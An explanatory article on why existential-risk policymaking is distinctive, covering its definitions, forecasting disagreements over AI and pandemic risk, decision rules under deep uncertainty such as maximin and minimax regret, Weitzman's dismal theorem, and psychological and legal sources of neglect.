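# What makes existential-risk policymaking distinctive

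## Existential risk as a subject of public policy

Existential-risk policy aims to prevent events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The hazards it covers include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments already deal with many of these separately, through space agencies, health ministries and arms-control treaties. In a small literature dating from the early 2000s, researchers argue that the hazards should also be considered together because they share features that ordinary policy areas lack. The features usually cited are probabilities nobody can measure, benefits of prevention that all countries and later generations share, technologies whose effects nobody yet knows, and competition that rewards taking risks.

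### Definitions, and a disputed case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the UK government's chief scientific adviser, replaced intelligent life with humanity. With that change, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a disaster that left a few survivors who could never rebuild would count. Global catastrophic risks are risks of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. They include all existential risks and many that are not existential.

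An asteroid impact could be a global catastrophe or an existential one, depending on the asteroid's size. *Existential Risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2017) repeats a rule of thumb from the US National Academy of Sciences that an object 1.5 km across would probably kill about a tenth of the world's population, while one 10 km across could kill everybody. Billions of people would survive the smaller impact, so only the larger would be existential, and objects that size strike only about once in 100 million years.

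It is harder to say whether a large nuclear war is an existential risk. The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, judged that blast, fire and radiation alone would be unlikely to kill the entire population of the United States or Russia. The threat to the species comes from smoke that blocks sunlight. In one model, an exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by around 8°C and stops food production for four to five years, leaving some people alive in parts of Australia and New Zealand. Even they would be in a difficult position. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience, rates Australia as resilient across the widest range of global catastrophes but still dependent on trade and international cooperation. Bostrom excludes a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, from existential risks because humanity would recover from it.

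The dispute is about whether humanity would recover from a catastrophe, and the answer affects how much weight a government gives the risk. History offers little help, since no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference in badness between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction ends the rest of human history. His argument assumes that the remaining 1% would rebuild. If they never could, the two wars would be much closer in badness. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics or environmental degradation are as causes of extinction, but concludes that their likelihood and scale strongly justify prevention. Whether a risk is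 classed as existential therefore affects its priority more than it affects the case for preventing it.

"Risk" in these definitions is relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first man-made existential risk because the people making the decision could not rule it out, even though it was in fact impossible. Governments often face a worse version of this problem, called deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on which model to use to estimate them.

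Most of the policy literature concentrates on human-made risks, and Beckstead and Ord give a simple calculation to support this focus. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 500 per century, the probability of surviving this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8%, so the true chance is probably lower. Humans have no comparably long record of surviving nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

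### Four basic ideas

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A £300,000 house with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of £300, so a sprinkler that halves the chance is worth £150 a year to an owner who cares only about averages. The same arithmetic makes tiny probabilities matter when the whole human species is at stake. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation among 8 billion people, before counting anyone born later. Beckstead and Ord infer that even an extremely small risk can carry an unacceptable expected loss. The Global Priorities Project also counts the value of humanity's long-term future, but accepts that people can reasonably reject the ethics behind that step. The calculation also requires a probability, which is unavailable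 under deep uncertainty.

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Someone who drives into a crowded city pays for the petrol but not for the harm the fumes do to other people. The standard remedy, which economists trace to Arthur Pigou's work of 1912, is to make the driver pay for that harm. *Climate policy* (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2011) applies this remedy to greenhouse gases. It also describes a positive externality in research on cleaner technology, which companies do too little of because their competitors benefit from what they learn. Similarly to the driver, a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses bears the cost of a sick technician but only a small fraction of the cost of a pandemic.

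A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. A street light, for example, shines on residents who paid for it and on strangers who did not, and a passer-by uses up none of its light. Protection from extinction has both properties on a world scale, since deflecting an asteroid would spare every country. Markets undersupply public goods because sellers cannot withhold them from people who refuse to pay. Protection from extinction is also a transgenerational public good, because a single generation pays for it while much of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

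Reducing existential risk is a global public good, so countries can free ride, benefiting from it while leaving others to provide it. Within a country, the state can prevent free riding by taxing everyone. No such authority exists between countries, and international law lets each state decide which agreements to join. A country that reduces existential risk therefore bears the full cost but, as the Global Priorities Project points out, receives only a small part of the benefit.

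### What governments can do

The available tools are mostly familiar. Governments can fund research and physical defences, such as the surveys that by 2017 had found around 94% of nearby asteroids at least 1 km wide. They can regulate dangerous work, tax harmful activities, or hold those who run them liable for damage and require insurance. They can negotiate treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989 and limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They can also prepare for recovery with food reserves, shelters and plans for rebuilding.

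Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort such measures by the point at which they stop a disaster:

- Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all.
- Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe, once under way, grows to a global scale.
- Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

(Disaster agencies use these words differently. In United Nations terminology "response" means emergency services during and just after a disaster, whereas here it includes work done years ahead to limit the damage.)

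The scheme has a small piece of mathematics behind it. Call c the probability that a given risk gets past prevention, g the probability that the resulting catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%. Then p is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three halves p. But a cut of five percentage points halves p if it is made to c, reduces p by a quarter if made to g, and reduces p to zero if made to e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability the available money can halve most often.

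For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, because the impact does global damage at once. Money for response would be wasted, so it makes sense to spend on detection and deflection beforehand and food production afterwards. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, returns diminish in each, so a large enough budget should be split among them.

The scheme also distinguishes between disasters of the same type, such as nuclear wars. A false alarm might start a nuclear war that causes a nuclear winter and starves the survivors. A conventional war might instead escalate to nuclear use and leave survivors who can feed themselves but never rebuild, until a later disaster kills them. More reliable warning systems help prevent false alarms but do much less to prevent deliberate escalation, which calls for diplomacy.

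Governments may know which measures would work and still not adopt them, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues state that their classification does not cover adoption. The literature on the distinctive features of existential-risk policymaking is largely an attempt to explain why governments might fail to adopt such measures.

### Where the list of features came from

By 2002, Bostrom had listed several ways in which existential risks differ from other policy problems. Trial and error is useless, he argued, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Institutions, norms and even fears developed in response to disasters that people survived, so they may be poorly suited to existential risks. Reducing existential risk is also a global public good. If future generations count, the harm is multiplied by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts later benefits.

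In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner sorted the reasons for neglecting catastrophic risks into cultural, psychological and economic factors, and treated discounting and the difference between risk and uncertainty as separate problems. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, described his subject as events with "extreme consequences and indeterminate probabilities". His remedies included standard policy tools such as cost-benefit analysis, taxes and institutional reform. In *The Big One*, a review for economists, Parson (2007) was persuaded that each of the book's four main risks deserved more effort, but thought the case for each rested on arguments specific to that risk. If Parson is right, these risks have less in common than a single list of features suggests.

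Bostrom returned to the topic in 2013 with *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the source of the definition of existential risk and the chart of scope against severity in the Global Priorities Project's 2017 report. By then the audience included governments. Beckstead and Ord wrote for the British government, and Finland's foreign ministry paid for the 2017 report.

| Feature | Bostrom, 2002 | Beckstead and Ord, 2014 | Global Priorities Project, 2017 |
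| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning by trial and error | yes | yes | in part (no track record) |
| Global public good | yes | yes | yes |
| Benefits to future generations | yes | yes | yes |
| Uncertain threats, speculative remedies | no | yes | yes |
| Technology that moves fast or resists control | no | yes | yes |
| Existing institutions fit badly | yes | no | yes |
| Concentrated costs, dispersed benefits | no | yes | no |
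| Psychological bias | yes | no | yes |

Beckstead and Ord also list the size of the stakes. None of the three lists includes race dynamics, in which each competitor cuts safety for fear that a less careful rival will get there first. Bostrom described arms races over nuclear weapons and molecular nanotechnology in the 2002 paper, but he discussed them under those two hazards, not in his list of general features.

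The agreement on public goods and future generations is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because the sources largely develop one idea rather than reach it independently. Beckstead, Ord and the Global Priorities Project all worked at Oxford, and the project thanked Ord for his comments and took its definition from Bostrom.

### A test of distinctiveness

A feature on the list is distinctive only if it is absent or much weaker in ordinary policy areas and also changes what a government can do. The combination of concentrated costs and dispersed benefits, for example, is common in ordinary policy, and Beckstead and Ord themselves call it "a classic recipe for regulatory failure". A constraint that governments face in every policy area may be important without being distinctive.

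A pension reform may take forty years to deliver its benefits, far longer than any politician's term, so a long horizon alone does not make existential-risk policymaking distinctive. Pension policy is easier in other ways. Actuaries have mortality tables, a parliament can legislate without asking other countries, and many of the people who will draw the pension already vote. A later government can amend a reform that goes wrong. Pensions also lack a large class of beneficiaries who do not yet exist, so that feature may still be distinctive of existential-risk policymaking.

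Road safety involves plenty of externalities, since a speeding driver endangers other people, but it also provides plenty of feedback. Bostrom names car accidents among the hazards that people learned to manage by experience. A transport ministry can lower the speed limit on some roads, compare the crashes there with crashes elsewhere, and revise its policy. Without that feedback, the ministry would lose its main method. The impossibility of trial and error therefore passes both parts of the test when existential risk is compared with road safety.

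Climate change is a much tougher comparison. Wagner and Zeckhauser describe it as more uncertain, more global and more long-term than most issues facing humanity. They concede that none of these traits is unique to climate, since many national security issues are just as global and reform of entitlements such as state pensions has a similar horizon. They think the combination sets climate apart. (A few lines later they call its global and long-term nature "unique", which is hard to reconcile with their own examples.) The claim about the combination seems right, because the traits make each other worse. Doubt about the damage gives a reluctant country an excuse to free ride, and its politicians have little reason to object when the benefits of acting are decades away.

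Existential risk shares uncertainty, global reach and long horizons with other policy problems such as climate change, though it may have them to a greater degree. It may also give governments less feedback on whether their policies are working. Wagner and Zeckhauser want governments to tighten or loosen a carbon cap or tax as they learn. They also warn that some changes are irreversible and that people will discover dangerous thresholds too late, so governments cannot learn everything about climate policy by experience. Still, governments can measure emissions and temperatures every year. A government trying to prevent an engineered pandemic that would kill nearly everyone has no comparable yearly measure. It can study smaller outbreaks, and how much the missing feedback matters depends on how well those predict the large one.

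## Deciding when the probabilities are not known

A government with no yearly measure of a danger has to rely on an estimate of its probability. The estimates are good for large asteroids, but well-informed people give figures for engineered pandemics and advanced AI that differ by a factor of ten or even several hundred, and nobody has a reliable way to tell who is right.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

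The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the odds or can measure them, as a casino can for roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty, people know what could happen but have no sound basis for the odds, as when they draw a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Under deep uncertainty, experts would also disagree about what the urn contains and how the draw works.

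Some statisticians see no real distinction between known and unknown probabilities. They argue that anyone who has to bet on an event reveals a probability for it, so an official who spends money on a danger has in effect chosen one. This seems right, but two officials could choose probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and neither could show the other to be wrong. Psychological research is of little help to them because, as Pilditch (2024) explains in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, experimenters traditionally tested people with urns and packs of cards whose probabilities the experimenters knew. People made systematic mistakes even on those problems.

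Asteroid impact is close to pure risk. The chance that an object 10 km across will hit Earth is roughly 1 in a million per century, and astronomers can improve on that average by tracking individual objects. Engineered pandemics are further from pure risk. Epidemiologists can learn how diseases spread from past outbreaks, but the probability of a deliberate release depends on what a few people will want and be able to do.

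A catastrophe caused by AI is the clearest case of deep uncertainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People in the industry call their best guess "p(doom)", but some mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, so they are not all estimating the same event.

### How far the estimates disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Participants forecast individually, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their figures. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so the institute paid participants for persuasive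 reasoning and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gave the overall medians, which appear here with two of the individual causes:

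| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was similar for AI, at about eight to one, and nuclear war, at about seven to one. The range is wider when estimates from outside the tournament are included. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at about 1 in 10,000, while the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century. Ord's estimate also covers permanent collapse, but that seems unlikely to explain a more than 300-fold difference.

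Months of argument did little to close the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they ran little risk of an embarrassing result. People who gave high figures for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, so a general outlook may explain part of the disagreement. The samples also differed in that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

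The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than the choice of respondents. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, but it fell to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Experts who have already thought about the question are probably less affected by its wording, but the tournament did not test them in the same way.

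By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Both groups also expected cleaner technology to advance faster than it did. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, although the median of all forecasts was somewhat more accurate than the typical individual.

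The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views of long-term risk, which would matter most to a government, were all close to zero. The mistakes about AI progress give some reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk, but fast progress and catastrophe are different events, so a forecaster could be wrong about progress and still be right about catastrophe.

Newer surveys still show disagreement. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, and a quarter gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. Wording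 again affected the answers. Respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 specialists judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. "Catastrophic" here included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Either falls far short of an existential catastrophe, so these estimates are less alarming than they sound next to the tournament's.

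A more promising approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, which suggests that part of the dispute was about how soon AI would become powerful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a newer survey in which many questions specify a scenario for AI progress. Conditional questions help separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its dangers, but officials must still decide which scenario to believe.

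### When the argument behind an estimate is wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set it out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of particle colliders as their main case. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. That figure holds only if their theory, model and arithmetic are sound. Call the calculated probability r, the chance that the argument is wrong w, and the chance of disaster if it is wrong d. The overall probability is

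P = (1 − w) × r + w × d.

If w and d are each 1 in 1,000, the second term is 1 in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Further work on r would then be nearly useless. The government would do better to check the argument or look for a separate one. If two fully independent safety arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million.

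Capable people do make errors of this kind. Scientists at Los Alamos were right that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. Nine years later, designers at the same laboratory underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would play almost no part in the reaction. They expected about 6 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15.

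The formula does not make every speculative danger serious. An error in a safety argument does not establish that the danger is serious, and d may be tiny. The formula shows why a reported risk of 1 in a billion is untrustworthy, but it does not supply a better number, because nobody has a good method for estimating d. The formula can also lower an estimate. If an argument for a 10% risk may be wrong, the overall probability could be well below 10%. Flawed arguments are only a mild problem for asteroid risk, because crater records, sky surveys and humanity's long survival provide separate checks.

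### The dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis usually deals with uncertainty by averaging over the possible outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for some catastrophes this average is infinite. He used climate change as his example, but the argument, which economists call the dismal theorem, applies to any danger with no known limit on the damage.

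1. Suppose future growth in living standards follows a bell curve and everyone knows its spread, or variance. Extreme outcomes are then negligible. The chance of a result ten standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 10^23.
2. In practice, analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. They must allow for the possibility that the true spread is larger than it looks, and averaging over the possibilities produces a fat tail. If they know the mean but have only three observations from which to estimate the spread, the chance of a result ten estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 1,000. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount restores the bell curve.
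3. An extra unit of consumption matters more to people the poorer they are. Write consumption as C = e^y, where y is growth, and the value of an extra unit as C^(−η) = e^(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk. As growth becomes more negative, this value rises exponentially.
4. The expected value of an extra unit is the sum of e^(−ηy) × f(y) over all y, where f(y) is the probability density. The tail of a bell curve shrinks faster than any exponential, so the sum is finite. A fat tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential, so ever worse outcomes eventually add more and more to the sum, and it has no limit.

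Weitzman did not take the theorem literally. Read that way, it implies that the present generation should give up almost everything to pass a little consumption to a future that might be destitute. He instead closed the model by putting a large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as regulators put a value on reducing the risk of a death. He argued that the answer would then depend heavily on this value and on the far end of the tail, perhaps more than on the discount rate.

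To show that the tail might matter in practice, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. After adding a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", and they now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged warming from a doubling very likely to be between 2°C and 5°C, though its definition leaves out some of the slow feedbacks that Weitzman added.

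William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is very fat, people are strongly averse to risk, and society cannot learn and change course in time. He also objected to the assumption that the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nobody behaves as if this were true, he argued, because anyone who accepted it would spend nearly all of the world's income to remove a minuscule chance of extinction.

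Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but the problem remains when losses are finite. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/√x, for any x above 1. The expected loss is 19 if losses cannot exceed 100, and 199 if they can reach 10,000. An analyst with no evidence about where the damage stops can therefore arrive at either figure. Extinction sets a limit of sorts, because nobody can lose more than everything, but officials still have to decide what everything is worth. One of Nordhaus's conditions, the inability to learn in time, is also more plausible for an engineered pandemic than for gradual warming.

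### Four rules for one decision

Suppose a policy costs 1 and would avert a loss of 1,000. Experts put the probability of the loss between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the expected loss is between 0.1 and 10. The policy breaks even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is inside the experts' range.

| Rule | What the government compares | Does it buy the policy? | Highest price it would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
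| Expected value | the cost and the expected loss, at its best guess of the probability | depends on the guess | between 0.1 and 10 |
| Maximin | the worst outcomes, 1 with the policy and 1,000 without | yes | 1,000 |
| Minimax regret | the largest regrets, 0.9 with the policy and 9 without | yes | 5.05 |
| Robust decision making | results across the entire range | yes, if it thinks probabilities below 1 in 1,000 implausible | no single figure |

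To use expected value, the government has to reduce the range to one number, and how it does so can determine its decision. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 1 in 200, which makes the policy well worth its cost. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is exactly 1 in 1,000, which leaves the government indifferent.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive here, but it ignores them even when they are available. A government following it would pay 999 to avert the loss even if the chance of it were 1 in a trillion. A milder version assumes the highest probability of the loss in the range, rather than the worst outcome, and would justify paying up to 10.

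Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a government that buys the policy spends 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.1, so its regret is 0.9. If the probability is 1 in 100, a government that does nothing bears an expected loss of 10 that it could have averted for 1, so its regret is 9. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smaller, so the government buys the policy.

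Robust decision making is more a procedure than a rule. Analysts test a policy across many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and look for changes to the policy that make it fail less often. In the example, they might propose a partial measure that costs 0.04 and averts half the loss. Even at 1 in 10,000, the lowest probability in the range, the measure averts an expected loss of 0.05. Its expected benefit therefore exceeds its cost throughout the range, so supporters of high and low estimates can both accept it.

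In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this procedure. They wrote deliberately varied scenarios for four kinds of AI crisis and rated how much different government capabilities would help in each. Under most of the decision rules they applied, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. When they counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, containing the deployment of an AI system ranked first. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and treat the ranking as tentative. If a larger study confirmed it, a government could start preparing before agreeing on the probabilities or the decision rule.

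Such exercises depend on who writes the scenarios, and a set of scenarios can omit the important future just as a single forecast can. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older US national planning set involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

Now suppose that the policy might itself cause a loss of 1,000, with a probability that also lies somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected net benefit could be anything from −10.9 to +8.9. Maximin now favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is a loss of 1,001 with the policy and 1,000 without it. Minimax regret also favours doing nothing, because the maximum regret is 10.9 with the policy and 8.9 without it. Both results depend entirely on the policy's price of 1, since both rules would produce a tie if the policy were free. If both disasters meant extinction, such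 a small price would hardly be a sensible reason for choosing whether to adopt the policy.

Evidence about the policy's own danger can change which rules favour it. If engineers could show that its risk was at most 1 in 100,000, its largest regret would fall to 0.91 and minimax regret would favour it again. Maximin over outcomes would still reject it, because that rule gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. If the government will commit to two probabilities, it can use expected value, and should buy if the first exceeds the second by more than 1 in 1,000. Robust decision making does not settle whether to adopt the original policy, but it does require analysts to look for a safer one.

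### Precaution and the dangers it creates

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a limited form of precaution in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He argued that governments should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even if they cannot assign it a reliable probability.

Sunstein began with expected value. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large an expected loss a small chance of catastrophe can represent, so a government that simply calculated expected losses would often do more than it does now. This is plausible for unfamiliar dangers, but people also overreact to vivid ones such as terrorism, as Sunstein has argued at length. His premise therefore supports calculating expected losses more accurately, which will sometimes mean spending less.

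His next premise is that politicians put off precaution without good reason, because its costs fall immediately and its benefits may arrive decades later. This justifies some pressure to act, but it is not evidence that any particular danger deserves the money.

The case for existential-risk policy depends most on the remaining premise, the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Without probabilities, policymakers cannot calculate expected value, and Sunstein thought it could then be reasonable to give special weight to the worst case. The philosopher John Rawls had earlier argued that maximin makes sense when people have reason to distrust any probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face alternatives whose worst outcome is intolerable. Paying 1 to avert a loss of 1,000 easily meets these conditions. A long halt to AI research would be much more contentious,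 because many people care a great deal about the medical and economic gains it would delay.

Sunstein also made the best-known objection to stronger versions of the principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a rule against taking any serious risk forbids every option, because precautions carry risks as well. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents, for example, may burn more coal. Policy analysts call it a risk-risk trade-off when a measure reduces one danger but increases another.

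Asteroid defence has a similar trade-off. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If the chance of such misuse were higher than that of a natural 10 km impact, a permanent deflection system would make humanity less safe. Funding telescopes first and building a deflector only if they find a threat avoids most of the problem, provided the warning comes early enough. The precautionary principle still works despite the objection if officials apply it to all the dangers a policy affects, but they then need at least a rough comparison of probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

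### Justifying a budget

A finance ministry normally asks for a risk's probability and impact, so a risk may drop out of the process if officials cannot supply the probability. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The natural impact of a 10 km asteroid is 1,000 times less likely than that threshold. Whether an engineered pandemic that ends humanity would be included depends on whose estimate officials believe. The superforecasters' median works out at about 1 in 780,000 a year, which is below the threshold. Ord's estimate, for his somewhat wider category, works out at about 1 in 3,000 a year, which is well above it.

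Spending the money will usually look wasteful afterwards. If the true probability in the earlier example is 1 in 100, then 99 times out of 100 the loss would not have happened anyway, and an auditor will find a cost of 1 and no visible benefit. Repeated warnings can lose credibility for a similar reason. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, imagine officials who sensibly evacuate an island whenever there is a 5% chance of a disastrous hurricane. Residents will on average leave needlessly 19 times before the disaster arrives (the chapter gives the figure as ten, which is too low), and may stop listening. An official who wants to avoid blame has reason to focus on a familiar danger with a credible probability estimate.

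That can leave a country prepared for the wrong disaster. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the UK's plans did not anticipate a disease that spread widely through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. The UK has since added an assessment of what its emergency services and government departments can do across different crises. Officials can defend spending on these capabilities more easily, because they can test whether a capability exists without knowing when anyone will need it.

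None of this is unique to existential risk. Weitzman developed his theorem for climate change, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser find fat tails and scarce experience in more ordinary catastrophes such as oil spills. Defence planners and Dutch flood engineers used methods for deep uncertainty before anyone applied them to AI. Existential risk differs in how long the uncertainty lasts. Climate scientists narrowed their range between 2007 and 2021 with better observations, and flood engineers see high water every few years. For an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe, only the catastrophe itself would settle the argument, so the range may stay wide for as long as the policy is needed.

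## Policy without experience to learn from

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that missing experience is a bigger obstacle for policymakers than missing probabilities. His title adapts the "tragedy of the commons", in which users of a shared resource, such as a fishery, each have reason to take too much and together ruin it. Societies often escape that tragedy because signals such as falling catches and rising prices come early enough for people to agree on limits. In a 2005 review of Posner's *Catastrophe*, Wiener pointed out that an asteroid or an engineered pathogen may give no such signal before it strikes.

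Wiener calls the neglect and mismanagement of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". He attributes it mainly to the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

### Sources of neglect

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most respondents guessed the reverse, because words that begin with R are easier to recall. The unavailability heuristic is the same shortcut applied to an event with no examples. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so people will tend to underrate the chance of one.

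People can also overestimate rare dangers. In a 1978 study led by Sarah Lichtenstein, participants severely overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death. Many of these, such as tornadoes, get plenty of news coverage, so examples come to mind easily. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that availability can cause too much precaution as well as too little. Wiener's version therefore predicts that people will neglect unprecedented disasters more than improbable ones. Films supply vivid images of asteroid strikes, but Wiener suspected that they mostly make the danger seem silly.

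Mass numbing is the failure of concern to grow with the number of people in danger. In the four studies in *Compassion Fade*, sympathy was strongest for a single person in need and began to decline when there were two, and donations fell with it. The effect also appeared in a small experiment about sea turtles in *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*. Participants who saw one victim gave $2.90 on average, and those who saw seven gave $1.86. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports finding no difference between appeals about one victim and about many, so the effect may depend heavily on the circumstances.

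These studies are about charitable giving, and their findings may not carry over from seven turtles to 8 billion people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about extinction itself. When asked in plain terms, most participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors, but more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that some of the apparent numbness comes from not having thought about the question.

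*Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (Wiener and Hamilton, 2025) describes a case involving real officials. NASA planned to quarantine the Apollo 11 astronauts in 1969 in case they brought back lunar microbes. But after the capsule splashed down in rough seas, the recovery team opened the hatch to get the men out, which released the air inside. Wiener and Hamilton see this as putting the safety of three known people ahead of protecting everyone from a remote danger. The team may instead have thought the danger negligible, although Carl Sagan had said that even a 1% chance of lunar organisms was too high to be complacent about.

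Underdeterrence is a matter of law more than psychology. Courts deter dangerous conduct by making people pay for the harm they cause, but nobody can pay more than they own. If a company with assets of £1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is £1 billion a year, but the company can expect to pay at most £1 million. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the company would pay nothing. This argument follows from how liability works, so it needs no experimental support. It is incomplete, though, because the company's directors presumably also want to avoid a disaster that could kill them.

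Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public often worries more than experts about hazards it has seen. Evidence from the 2022 forecasting tournament is mixed, because the public's median estimate of extinction risk was close to the experts' under one wording of the question and far lower under another.

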